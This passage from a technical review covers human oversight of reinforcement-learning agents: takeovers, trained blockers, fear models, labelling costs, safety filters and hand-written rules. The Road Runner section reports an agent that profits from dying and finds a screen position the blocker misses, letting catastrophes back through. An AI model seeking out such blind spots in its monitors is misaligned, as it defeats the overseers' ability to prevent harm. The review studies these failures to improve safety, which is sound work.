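plus a term that is tiny when h is small. With γ = 0.99, as in the experiments, this is 100 times h + m. To guarantee a risk below 1 per cent, the person's two kinds of error together must stay below about one in 10,000 steps.

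Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to drones earlier, in *Intervention Aided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Practical Policy Optimization in Navigation*. They trained neural networks to turn a drone's sensor readings into control signals, in simulation and in real flights, and report that this training made the drone navigate better and need far fewer interventions. In *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Goecks (2020) found that combining demonstrations with interventions taught a policy faster than standard supervised learning in simulated drone tasks.

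### Robot arms trained with live corrections

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, the robot-arm system that later work most often uses for comparison. It learns on the real robot from camera images, with no simulator. The operator first spends about five minutes collecting examples of success and failure to train a classifier. The agent's reward is 1 when the classifier detects success and 0 otherwise. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations before training begins.

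During training, the operator watches the arm and corrects it with a 3D mouse. The program keeps demonstrations in one store and the robot's experience in another, and draws half of every training batch from each. Takeovers go into both stores, so the agent learns from them more often than from its other experience. The agent can eventually outperform the operator because it maximises reward instead of copying the operator's actions.

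Luo and colleagues gave an imitation baseline comparable human help. For most tasks this was HG-DAgger with the same number of episodes and corrections:

| Task | Training time | Success, imitation | Success, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Fitting a car dashboard with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Passing an object between two arms | 2.5 hours | 79% | 100% |
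| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 hours | 8% | 100% |

Imitation had an average success rate of 49.7 per cent across all the tasks. HIL-SERL was also faster, finishing in 5.4 seconds on average, compared with 9.6 for imitation. The operator took over for long stretches at first, but later needed to make only short corrections, and the share of time under human control fell to zero by the end of training.

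The corrections were essential for some tasks. With 200 demonstrations but no live corrections, success fell to 48 per cent on the memory card task and to zero on the dashboard task, although an agent still flipped an object in a pan successfully every time. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, agents never succeeded at any of the three tasks.

These figures come from 100 trials per task in a controlled setting. A robot that fails 3 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 100 trials without a failure, so a perfect score does not rule out a rare accident. Besides the human takeovers, a low-level controller provided protection by limiting the arm's motion in tasks that involved contact.

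HIL-SERL did less well in another team's tests. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared its own method with HIL-SERL on five tasks. HIL-SERL averaged 81 per cent success, and people controlled the robot for 34.3 per cent of the training steps. For folding a towel, they controlled it for half the steps. HIL-SERL inserted a memory card successfully 85 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent in the earlier results. Adding an automatic recovery system raised average success to 88 per cent and cut the human share of steps to 14.6 per cent. The system tracks an estimate of how close the robot is to finishing. If the estimate stops rising for a while, the system steers the robot towards a good state stored from past takeovers. Each task's success rate comes from 20 trials, so a five-point difference is a single trial.

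Other successors reduce the human effort. In *Res-HIL* (2026), a robot learned to put a peg in a hole sooner than with HIL-SERL and with a smaller share of human control. On a harder version of the task, people had to keep helping for longer, and the two methods ended with similar success. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the operator's takeovers with automatic ones. On five of six tasks, its robot reached 100 per cent success at least as quickly as with HIL-SERL.

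On the hardest assembly task in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), HIL-SERL reached only 10 per cent success after 140 minutes, while the paper's method reached 62.5 per cent after 122. In *π\*0.6* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained a large general-purpose robot model on the model's own attempts and on corrections by experts. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the work done in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate.

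### How much help, and in what form

Arabneydi, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Design Real-World Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning*, varied how much advice agents received. The agents controlled simulated drones that had to stop enemy drones from reaching a restricted area. With an expert's advice 10 per cent of the time, the agents learned faster and performed better than with none. At 20 per cent they did better still, and the results varied less between training runs. At 100 per cent the agents only imitated the expert, and they did poorly in test situations that differed from training. The researchers attribute this to the agents having no chance to explore for themselves.

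The experiment does not identify the best amount, which could be anywhere between 20 and 100 per cent, or even somewhat below 20. The advisers during training were programs, which do not tire or contradict themselves as people do. A human operator did help in one further test, in which two enemy drones acted as decoys for a third. The trained agents were fooled when they acted alone but succeeded with the operator's help.

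How often and how long the person takes over also affects learning. In a single run of HACO where the person took over less often but for longer, the agent completed 40 per cent of its test drives instead of 83. Luo and colleagues likewise found that robots learned faster when people made specific corrections and let them explore freely in between. They warn against repeated long takeovers that end in success, especially early in training, because these make the agent overestimate the value of its situation. If a person takes over and inserts the memory card every time the robot grips it badly, the reward for success also raises the value the agent assigns to the bad grip, so it is less likely to learn to avoid it.

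*Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found in a user study that making short corrections to agents also took less mental effort than controlling them throughout.

### Late takeovers and misleading silence

Most of these methods assume that a person takes over at the right moment. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GAINS* by showing two operators 100 videos of robot failures, five times each, and asking when they would step in. For both operators, more than half of the chosen times differed by over a third of a second between viewings of the same video. For one of them, 13 per cent differed by more than 3.3 seconds. A car at 108 kilometres per hour covers 10 metres in a third of a second and 100 metres in 3.3 seconds, and needs about 64 metres to brake. Some tasks leave no time for a takeover. For a robot whipping a Jenga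 block, Luo and colleagues relied on 30 demonstrations instead of live corrections.

A late takeover can also lead the learning algorithm to penalise the wrong action. *Q-OIL* (2026) examines real takeover data and finds that the agent's action at the moment of a takeover was usually about as good as its actions at other times. The takeovers differed in that progress had stalled or reversed over the preceding steps. The algorithm can pass part of the penalty back to those steps. With γ = 0.99, an action 30 steps before the takeover receives 0.99³⁰ ≈ 74 per cent of the penalty, but so does any harmless action at the same distance.

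The absence of a takeover is even harder to interpret. In Zhang and colleagues' simulated tasks, the agent loses 1 point for the step just before a takeover or for a safety violation, and gains 10 for finishing the task. Every other step scores 0, whether the person approved of it, failed to notice the danger or hesitated. If a car speeds through a blind junction when nothing is coming, the person may not react, and the agent then gets no sign that it took a risk.

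People can fail to take over even when something is clearly wrong. *Evaluation of a semi-autonomous attentive listening system with takeover prompting* (2024) describes pilot experiments in which operators listened to a conversation between a person and a machine and could take over whenever it broke down. Nearly half never did, even during long silences. If an agent had been trained on those sessions and the absence of a takeover had counted as approval, it would have learned that the silences were acceptable.

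Zhang and colleagues deal with inconsistent takeover timing by having the agent estimate the full range of results for several possible actions, then pick the one whose worst results are least bad. This gave a 22 per cent higher success rate than RLIF, an earlier method that treats every takeover as an exact label. The method makes the agent more cautious in situations where people sometimes step in, but it can't warn the agent of a danger if nobody stepped in.

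Takeovers can also make a policy look better than it is, because a person's help can make a run succeed that would otherwise have failed. Luo and colleagues suspect that this inflated HG-DAgger's training scores. *Physical AI* therefore counts a run as assisted if a person stepped in at any point, even if the robot finished alone, and *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) counts only unassisted runs as successes. Anyone deciding whether a robot can work unsupervised needs to know its success rate without help.

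Finally, unlike vetoing single actions, a takeover requires someone who can do the task at full speed, starting from whatever position the agent has got into.

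## Blocking dangerous actions by hand, then training a blocker

Blocking single actions takes less skill than taking over the controls because, as William Saunders points out in *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), it is often easier to check whether an action is safe than to specify the best one. But the overseer has to watch every step, and an agent can need 100 million steps to learn a task. In 2017, Saunders and colleagues tested a way to reduce this work, in which a person blocked dangerous actions for a few hours and a classifier trained on those decisions then took over the blocking.

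### The procedure

Saunders and colleagues call their scheme HIRL, for "human intervention reinforcement learning". It runs as follows:

1. A new agent starts to play a game, slowed down so that a person can keep up. At each step the person sees the state s and the action a that the agent proposes.
2. If the action is safe, the program sends it to the game. If it is catastrophic, the person sends a safe action a\* instead, and the agent receives a penalty r\* in place of the normal reward.
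3. The program stores every pair (s, a) with a label that records whether the person blocked it.
4. After about four and a half hours, the researchers pause the game and train the blocker, a neural network that predicts from s and a whether the person would block.
5. They set the threshold on the network's output so low that, as far as they can tell, it misses no catastrophe. The price is more false alarms.
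6. The blocker replaces the person for good, and the game runs at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

The blocker stays in place even after the agent has mastered the game, because the agent may still explore at random or forget what it has learned. The same blocker can also guard a different agent, so researchers who try several learning algorithms on one task only have to label once.

A blocked action needs a replacement. A full version of the scheme would also learn the replacements a person chooses, but Saunders and colleagues used simpler rules. In Pong the blocker always moved the paddle up, and in Space Invaders it kept the agent's movement but removed the shot. In Road Runner the agent received a penalty for each blocked action and had to choose again until the blocker accepted its choice. To keep the agent from getting stuck, the blocker always accepted the action with the lowest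 danger score, even if every available action was dangerous.

The scheme works only for tasks that give a person time to react. Some physical tasks are too fast, and slowing down a computer task may make the agent's learning too slow to be useful.

### Results in three Atari games

Nobody minds if an agent dies a million times in an Atari game, so the researchers had to declare certain outcomes catastrophic. They chose only locally avoidable ones, which a different action at the last moment would still prevent:

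| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The agent's paddle enters a zone near the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots the barriers that protect it | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent dies on the first level, usually by touching the Coyote that chases it | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 without oversight |

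Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Blocking did not appear to slow learning, and agents with a blocker scored much better than agents that received only penalties.

The Pong blocker also worked for agents it had not learned from, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The blocker stopped that agent every time. But the danger in Pong is very easy to recognise, because it depends on little more than the height of one paddle.

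In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left of the screen, and after a few penalties for shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier. It rarely went under the other two barriers, so the person had little chance to label shots at them. The researchers estimated that waiting for enough examples would have taken 70 hours, so they started some episodes in the centre or on the right.

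In Road Runner, the death rate fell by a factor of 50 to 0.0001 per frame, which is still about 100 deaths in every million frames. This fails the paper's own standard, under which even one catastrophe is unacceptable.

### How the agent got past the Road Runner blocker

Road Runner is harder partly because the agent can profit from dying. If it dies at the right moment, it repeats part of the first level. It earns more points there than on the second level, which takes a long time to master, so ordinary agents learn to die on purpose.

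An early version of the blocker stopped the usual form of the trick, and deaths were rare for a long time. After 16 million frames, the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. In videos, the agent now moved along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote. That position looks different from the others in the game, which is presumably why the blocker failed to detect the danger.

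The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the blocker, and trained it again. The death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. Such a large improvement from 20 minutes of work suggests checking existing labels before collecting more. However, the researchers only found out that the labels needed checking because the agent had already died many times.

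The episode also shows why a miss rate measured on stored examples can be misleading. Suppose a blocker misses one way of dying in a thousand. An agent that gains nothing by dying would die that way only occasionally. But an agent that earns points by dying has millions of frames of random exploration in which to find that death, and will then repeat it, so the blocker will miss nearly all of its attempts. Anyone who relies on a blocker should therefore check whether the agent can ever earn reward by causing the catastrophe.

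### Why penalties alone did not work

As a baseline, Saunders and colleagues tried a simpler scheme that dropped the trained blocker and relied on the penalty. A person blocked all catastrophes at the start of training, as before, but afterwards the agent received only a large penalty for each one. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty exceeded the best score the agents ever achieved in an episode, so the points gained from a catastrophe could never outweigh it. In Space Invaders, the learning algorithm cut all rewards to +1 or −1, so the penalty could not be that large. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but the rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the games.

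There were two plausible reasons. The agent in Pong used an algorithm called A3C, whose policy picks actions at random according to their probabilities, so it could have been hitting on bad actions by chance. Or it could have been forgetting that they were bad. To find out, the researchers took the Pong agent with its blocker in place and counted how often it attempted a catastrophe. They did this with and without further learning, and with a policy that either drew actions at random or always took the most probable one:

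| Learning | Choice of action | Attempted catastrophes per episode (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Continues | Random | 0.012 (0.004) |
| Continues | Most probable | 0.079 (0.017) |
| Switched off | Random | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Switched off | Most probable | 0 (0) |

Removing the randomness while the agent was still learning made the attempts more frequent, so chance was not the main cause. Switching off learning cut the rate to a quarter, and then removing the randomness as well brought it to zero. The probability that the trained agent's network assigned to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion, which is appropriate, and 0.3.

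Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, explain how this happens. Many agents learn from a store of recent experience. Once an agent avoids a danger, it adds no new examples of it, and the old ones eventually drop out of the store. The Space Invaders agent in the blocking experiments kept its latest million steps. If such an agent caused its last catastrophe at step 500,000, its store would contain no catastrophes after step 1,500,000. As the network keeps changing, its estimate for the dangerous action can then rise, because no stored example corrects it. Keeping every experience doesn't solve the problem, because catastrophes become a vanishingly small share of the examples.

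Lipton and colleagues' simplest demonstration is a game in which a player walks on a hill that rises to the right. Standing higher earns more reward, but there is a fatal drop beyond the right-hand edge. The solution is to walk left above a certain height and right below it. A standard DQN agent, which uses a neural network to estimate the return of each action, quickly learned to do this. With further training, it drifted into always walking right and fell. They compare this to a robot barber that earns more praise the closer it shaves.

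Their remedy is a second network, F, which estimates the probability that a state leads to catastrophe within a set number of steps. It learns from two separate stores, one of dangerous states and one of safe states, and takes half of each training batch from each. Since catastrophes are rare, the store of dangerous states never has to discard anything. The program then subtracts the estimate from the value that the agent learns to predict:

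y = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, Q is the estimated return of the best next action a′, and λ is the weight of the fear term. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time near danger, an accurate fear model lowers average reward by at most λε. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.005 per step.

On the hill, every agent with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs. In the Atari game Asteroids the agent scored higher and died less, but in Seaquest it scored higher and died about as often as before. The number of steps in the danger zone also mattered. When the task was to balance a pole on a cart, some fear models detected danger only five moves before the pole fell, which was too late to save it, so the researchers had to widen the zone to 20 moves. A fear model also learns only from catastrophes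 that have already happened. It can stop an agent from repeating them, whereas a person who blocks actions can supply examples of danger before any harm occurs.

A penalty can also be too large to learn from. When Rahtz and colleagues trained a standard agent to collect apples in an arena without walls, it learned the task with a penalty of 1 for falling off the edge, but with penalties of 5 or 10 it never settled on a working policy. In another version of the arena, the agent's reward depended on the distance between two blocks on the floor. The standard agent pushed the blocks apart, which kept its reward high until the end of the episode. An agent whose reward is held high in this way would not receive a penalty.

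Forgetting remains a problem with newer algorithms. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) trained agents on a series of simulated tasks that all shared one definition of safety. With CPO, an algorithm built to limit safety violations, violations spiked when the task changed from operating a faucet to pressing a button, and again when the button task returned. A method with added protection against forgetting avoided these spikes, though apparently by giving up some performance.

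### What the labels cost

A blocker that never retires avoids the problem of forgetting, but someone has to label enough examples to train it. If t is the time a person needs per label and N the number of labels, the total time is C = t × N. Most of the labels are of harmless actions, since the agent only attempts a catastrophe now and then. Let ρ be the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and N_cat the number of catastrophes that the blocker needs to learn from. Then N = ρ × N_cat, and

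C = t × ρ × N_cat

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe once in 166 observations, and the blocker needed 120 of them:

0.8 s × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 s ≈ 4.4 hours

The ratio was this low because the agent was a beginner. After about 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, and ρ rose to around 100,000. Suppose the researchers had started with an agent that already behaved like this, perhaps after practice in a similar game. The same blocker would then have cost

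0.8 s × 100,000 × 120 = 9,600,000 s ≈ 110 days

These are 24-hour days. At eight hours a day, the labelling would take 333 working days, and the resulting classifier would only keep a paddle away from the bottom of the screen.

So the better an agent already avoids a danger, the more human time it takes to train a blocker against it. Dangers deep inside a task also take more human time, because the agent needs longer to reach them. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent can die by walking off a ledge, and Saunders and colleagues estimate that it might take 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges. At 0.8 seconds a frame, a person would have to watch for about two and a half years without a break.

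Saunders and colleagues put the limit on labelling speed at about a tenth of a second per observation, which would still take 14 days instead of 110. A classifier that learns from fewer examples would lower N_cat. An agent that learns from less experience could shorten or lengthen the labelling, because it reaches the distant dangers sooner but also learns sooner to avoid them, which raises ρ. Lowering ρ is the most promising way to save time, since it can differ by a factor of several hundred between a beginner and a trained agent.

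### Meeting the danger early

One way to lower ρ is to put the agent near danger on purpose. The changed starting positions in Space Invaders did this and cut labelling from an estimated 70 hours to a few. *Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) did it more systematically in simulated tasks where an agent had to avoid an obstacle. Some episodes started next to the obstacle, and the penalty for hitting it was hidden so the agent would not learn to stay away while the person was labelling. Each label took about a tenth of a second, and the labelling phase lasted three to five hours depending on the task.

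Both teams knew in advance where the danger was. Developers can't place the agent beside dangers they haven't identified, so the blocker will cover only the ones they thought of.

Outside simulation, collecting the training examples is itself risky. If a blocker needs 120 examples of attempted catastrophes, a person must stop all 120. To have a 95 per cent chance of doing so, they could miss no more than about one in 2,300, assuming misses are independent. Deliberately seeking out danger reduces the hours of supervision but not the accuracy required, and it puts the person under the pressure of frequent emergencies.

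It is safer to encounter danger in a simulator. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, avoid continuous human oversight because they consider it an infeasible burden. Their program learns a simulator of a car-racing game from recordings. A person then drives in this simulator for a few minutes and is free to veer onto the grass or hit other cars. Afterwards, the person compares pairs of clips from their own driving, chooses the one they prefer in each pair, and says whether safety was the reason.

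In ordinary preference learning, choosing the first clip always sets the label μ to 1. Here the label depends on the stated reason, so choosing the first clip for safety might set μ to 1, and choosing it for any other reason might set μ to 0.75. In the Bradley–Terry model, μ = 0.75 is fitted exactly when the first clip's total reward is higher by ln 3 ≈ 1.1, while with μ = 1 training keeps pushing the two rewards further apart. The label therefore records some information about how much worse the unsafe clip was, which a bare comparison omits. In tests with real users, the reasons could make the trained agent markedly safer in the respects people had named, though it sometimes performed worse or was less safe in other respects.

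This method produces a reward model, though, which the agent uses to plan its own actions. There is no separate blocker, so if the simulator or the reward model is wrong about a danger, nothing else stops the action.

### Calling the person only in unfamiliar situations

The person can also save hours by resting while the agent is in familiar situations. In Montezuma's Revenge, they could return whenever the agent was about to enter a new room. In *Q&A with William Saunders*, Saunders says that a blocker may be unable to take over completely in many domains, because the agent meets some situations only late in training. The person must then either watch throughout or have a reliable way of knowing when to return.

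If the task can wait, the person does not have to be on duty. The program can block every action that would lead somewhere unfamiliar and queue it for review. But it must never mistake a new danger for a familiar situation, which is hard to achieve.

*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (2022) makes this idea precise for cases where the possible safety rules are known. Its algorithm, SABRE, keeps every candidate rule that fits the labels so far. A person labels an action only when the remaining rules disagree about it, and the agent can use only policies that are safe under all of them. Suppose the only unknown is the highest safe speed on a bend, and a person has labelled 30 kilometres per hour safe and 60 unsafe. Only speeds in between need a label. The program can narrow the limit to within one kilometre per hour with five more labels by testing the midpoint of the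 remaining range against the person's judgement each time, while the car keeps to speeds already known to be safe. The safety guarantee fails if the true rule is not among the candidates.

For richer environments the program has to judge how similar a new state is to old ones. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* proves that this can work, with questions that become ever rarer, but the guarantee weakens quickly as states become more complex. If n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state, the bound on the agent's total shortfall against its mentor over T steps grows like

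T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

Ignoring constant factors, for a million steps this is about 32,000 (3 per cent of the steps) when n is 1, and about 530,000 (53 per cent) when n is 10. A camera image has thousands of dimensions, so the theorem guarantees very little for images, though an agent may do much better than this worst-case bound.

The practical evidence is also discouraging. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) uses CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right in training but could be anywhere in the test. The agent ran past the coin to the right-hand wall because it had learned to go right instead of to the coin. The researchers let it ask for help from a second agent, trained on the test levels, whenever some measure of uncertainty was high.

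Asking for help based on any of five measures of the agent's confidence in its action gave better results than no help. But the agent mostly asked after reaching the wall, when it had already missed the coin. A detector trained to spot unusual images did somewhat better, but it did not beat asking equally often at random moments. Random requests did significantly better than confidence-based ones, probably because more of them came early in the level.

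The picture contained the information needed. To set a theoretical upper limit, the researchers trained a helper directly on the test levels. It asked for help 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was in view and never when it was not, and it far outperformed everything else. The researchers attribute the failure to the original agent's lack of any internal representation of the coin. The coin's position had never mattered in training, so the network had learned to ignore it, and no measure computed from that network could detect a misplaced coin.

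This result comes from one game, where missing a coin harms nobody, but it is evidence against using the agent's own uncertainty to decide when to bring the person back. The blocker of Saunders and colleagues at least had its own network and received a larger, coloured picture of the game, while the agent in Pong and Road Runner got a small grey one. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced YRC-Bench, a benchmark for this problem in which a program has to decide when to hand control to an expert in changed environments, without having practised with an expert beforehand.

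### Looking ahead with a learned model

The original blocker judges one action at a time, so it helps only if changing the last action before an accident would prevent it. For other accidents, even a complete record may not show which action to block. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* describes a chain of states in which every available action leads to the next state and finally to disaster. Blocking the final action achieves nothing because the mistake was the earlier action that entered the chain. The paper suggests that where such accidents are rare enough, experts could trace the cause of each one, as investigators do after an aircraft crash.

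A model that predicts the next state offers an automatic way to look along the chain. Learned models first entered this line of work for another purpose, which was to save labels. Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, had an agent choose its early actions by planning with a learned model while a person blocked dangerous ones for up to 1,000 steps. A blocker then took over. After 200 episodes a standard model-free agent, which had first learned from the planner's successful runs, continued for another 1,000. The tests used a small grid with fires and the DeepMind island on which a robot has to avoid the water:

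| | Catastrophes, small grid | Catastrophes, island |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | 162 | 188 |
| Standard agent with blocker | 54 | 157 |
| Agent with learned model | 49 | 100 |
| Agent with learned model and blocker | 7 | 22 |

The combination worked best, and in the small grid the model alone prevented about as many catastrophes as the blocker alone. Prakash and colleagues also measured the island blockers on examples held back from training:

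| Steps labelled | Miss rate, with model | Miss rate, without | Blocked actions that were dangerous, with model | Blocked actions that were dangerous, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0% | 2% | 69% | 53% |
| 750 | 8% | 0% | 80% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 4% | 81% | 70% |
| 2,000 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 78% |

The model reduced the number of false alarms. The paper says it also reduced misses, but the paper's figures show an average miss rate of 2 per cent with the model and 1.5 per cent without it.

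More worryingly, the miss rates measured on held-out examples were a very poor guide to how many catastrophes would get through. The blockers used in the training runs had learned from 1,000 steps and had measured miss rates of 0 and 4 per cent, yet 22 and 157 catastrophes happened on the island with them in place. A blocker that misses 4 per cent should have prevented nearly all of the standard agent's 188 catastrophes, but it prevented about a sixth. The agent may have made many more attempts, or it may have reached situations unlike those in the test set.

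The method of Xu and colleagues, called MBHI, uses the learned model to extend the blocker's view. Before each action, the program predicts where the agent's current policy would lead over the next several steps, and the blocker scores every predicted state. The danger of continuing is

p = max over predicted steps of the average danger score

The average covers four copies of the blocker and four of the model, so it doesn't depend on any single network. If p exceeds a threshold, a planner replaces the action with the first step of a safer route. The person only has to mark the obstacle as unsafe, not foresee how the agent might hit it.

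Two versions of a task called PuckWorld show the benefit of looking ahead. In both, a puck with a top speed of 0.025 units per step has to reach a target without entering a forbidden area. In one version, the puck can change its speed by up to 0.025 per step, so it can stop at once. In the other, it can change its speed by only 0.002 per step and needs about 13 steps to stop from full speed. Xu and colleagues compared MBHI with their own version of the 2017 scheme, which had the same blocker and planner but did not look ahead. Their version of the 2017 scheme coped with the puck that could stop at once, but failed with the slow-braking one and in three further tasks with a robot arm and a four-legged walker. MBHI had almost no catastrophes in either version of PuckWorld and fewer than the other methods in the other tasks.

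This is the closest to a replication of the 2017 result, and it confirms both the success and its limit. With MBHI, somebody has to set how far ahead the program looks, and if that distance is shorter than the agent's stopping distance, the warning comes too late. Looking further than necessary took more computation and did not reduce catastrophes much. The method was also sensitive to its other settings.

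More recent work extends the idea to robots that see through cameras. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) compresses each image into a list of numbers z, 544 of them in one experiment, and learns to predict how z changes with each action. A classifier ℓ(z) is negative where the robot has failed. The program then looks for a value V that, in its simplest form, satisfies

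V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max V(z′) }

where the maximum runs over all possible actions and z′ is the state that follows. If V is negative, the robot has either failed already or will fail whatever it does. This differs from MBHI, which asks only where the current policy would lead. Such a *latent safety filter* can leave the robot alone until the last moment at which some action still avoids the failure. No one has to choose a look-ahead distance, but unlike a shield computed from a written specification, the filter is only as good as its learned model and classifier.

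Both can be wrong. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) points out that in unfamiliar situations the model may predict a harmless future that will not happen. The filter then misses new kinds of failure, and sometimes known ones. The paper makes the filter account for the model's uncertainty so that it can avoid situations where the predictions are unreliable. This again raises the problem of recognising unfamiliar situations.

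Even in familiar situations, a filter can distinguish only what the compressed image retains. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) examines the consequences of this limit. For example, a robot's model may not record whether a cup is full. If tilting the cup is harmless in 95 cases and spills acid in 5, the filter cannot tell the 100 cases apart, so it has to allow all of them or stop all of them. If its makers require a very low miss rate, it will block the 95 harmless actions too, and changing the threshold cannot separate them from the dangerous ones. The problem has to be fixed earlier, for example by training the model on safety labels as well as images, or by giving the filter a separate network that learns only from the safety labels.

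## Hand-written rules, monitors and fallback controllers

A person who already knows which actions are dangerous can write a *fixed rule* against them in advance, and a program can apply it from the first step of training. This takes no labelled examples or hours of watching the agent, but the rule covers only what its writer thought of.

### Writing rules for a robot arm

Suppose a robot arm learns to move parts around a workbench. People reach into one corner of the bench, so the arm must stay out of it, and it must never move faster than half a metre per second. The agent proposes a movement ten times a second, and a program checks each proposal before the motors receive it:

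| Order | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The camera and the joint sensors disagree about the arm's position by more than 1 cm | Stop: brake, and wait for a person to restart the arm |
| 2 | The gripper is less than 12 cm from the no-go zone and the movement would bring it closer | Forbid: brake, and let the agent propose something else |
| 3 | The arm is about to grip an object that is not on the list of known parts | Ask: hold still until a person allows or denies the action |
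| 4 | The proposed speed is above 0.5 metres per second | Replace: move in the same direction at 0.5 metres per second |
| 5 | The movement stays inside the marked work area | Allow |
| Default | No rule matches | Forbid |

The program goes down the list and applies the first rule that matches. After a replacement, it checks the new movement from the top.

The order matters when two rules match. If the gripper is 10 cm from the zone and the agent proposes to move towards it at 0.8 metres per second, rules 2 and 4 both apply. With the order above, the arm brakes. If rule 4 came first and ended the check, the arm would enter the zone at a permitted speed.

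The default applies in every situation the rule writer overlooked. An oversight leads to a miss if the program allows whatever no rule mentions, and to a false alarm if the program forbids it. The false alarm is the better error when the action could be catastrophic. Forbidding by default works for a robot arm because braking and holding still is usually safe. Switching off a drone's motors in flight is unsafe, so its rules need a safer response than "stop".

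The 12 cm in rule 2 come from the arm's braking distance. If v is the speed, τ the time between checks and a the braking power, the arm needs

distance = vτ + v²/(2a)

With v = 0.5 metres per second, τ = 0.1 seconds and a = 2 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 11.25 cm, made up of 5 cm before the next check and 6.25 cm of braking. Rule 2 does not check anything beyond this distance. A shield works out which actions lead to trouble many steps later.

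Abel and colleagues show that a protocol program, placed between the agent and its environment, can enforce any list of forbidden state-action pairs. People who use AI agents for office work or programming write similar lists of what an agent may do without asking.

### How much the rule writer has to know

Writing the no-go rule only requires knowing where the zone is. Other rules require judging how good each action is, and Abel and colleagues work out how accurate that judgement has to be.

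Let Q\*(s, a) be the true value of action a in state s, meaning the return the agent can expect if it takes a and then acts as well as possible. The writer doesn't know Q\* but has an estimate, Q_H, that is never wrong by more than β for any state or action. The rule is to allow an action only if

Q_H(s, a) ≥ (highest Q_H of any action in s) − 2β

This rule never removes an optimal action. The writer may rate the best action up to β too low and another action up to β too high, so the best action's estimate is at most 2β below the highest one. Every action the rule allows has a true value within 4β of the best, because its estimate can be up to 2β below the highest one and the two errors can add up to another 2β to the gap.

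For example, suppose β = 1 and the arm can move a part in two ways, with true values of 100 and 96. If the writer estimates them at 99 and 97, the gap is exactly 2β, so both actions stay. An action worth 95 could not pass as long as the writer's errors were within the limit.

The paper also makes the stronger claim that the value of the agent's whole policy never falls more than 4β below the optimum. The proof does not establish this. It limits the loss from each single choice, assuming the agent acts perfectly afterwards, but an agent can make a slightly bad choice at every step, and those losses can add up.

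The two ways of moving a part illustrate the difference. Suppose the good way earns 10 points each time, the poor way earns 6, and the arm faces the same choice forever with γ = 0.9. Always choosing the good way is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. Choosing the poor way once and the good way from then on is worth 6 + 0.9 × 100 = 96, which is 4 below the best and so within the limit. But always choosing the poor way is worth only 6/(1 − 0.9) = 60, which is 40 below the best.

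To find the general limit, let D be the largest possible shortfall of a policy that uses only allowed actions. The first choice costs at most 4β, and the shortfall from the next state onwards is at most D, discounted by γ:

D ≤ 4β + γD, and therefore D ≤ 4β/(1 − γ)

With β = 1 and γ = 0.9 this gives 40, so the example reaches the limit exactly. With γ = 0.99 the limit is 400. A learning agent would normally discover that the good way yields more reward, but the claim is supposed to hold for any agent at any time, including a bad one at the start of training.

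The weaker result is still useful for catastrophes, because the writer can be very inaccurate about everything else. In the lava grid, reaching the goal earns 1 point and stepping into the lava loses 200. A writer whose estimates are off by β = 40 cannot tell which route is best, but the rule is certain to forbid a step into the lava, because 4β is 160, which is less than 200.

The limit β has to hold for every state and action, so the guarantee fails if the writer mistakes even one lava cell for ordinary floor. Because values are averages, the rule can also allow rare accidents. A move with one chance in a hundred of ending in the lava lowers the average return by about 2 points, so with β = 1 the rule may allow it repeatedly. An overseer who wants to rule out even rare accidents has to limit their probability directly, as some of the recovery methods below do.

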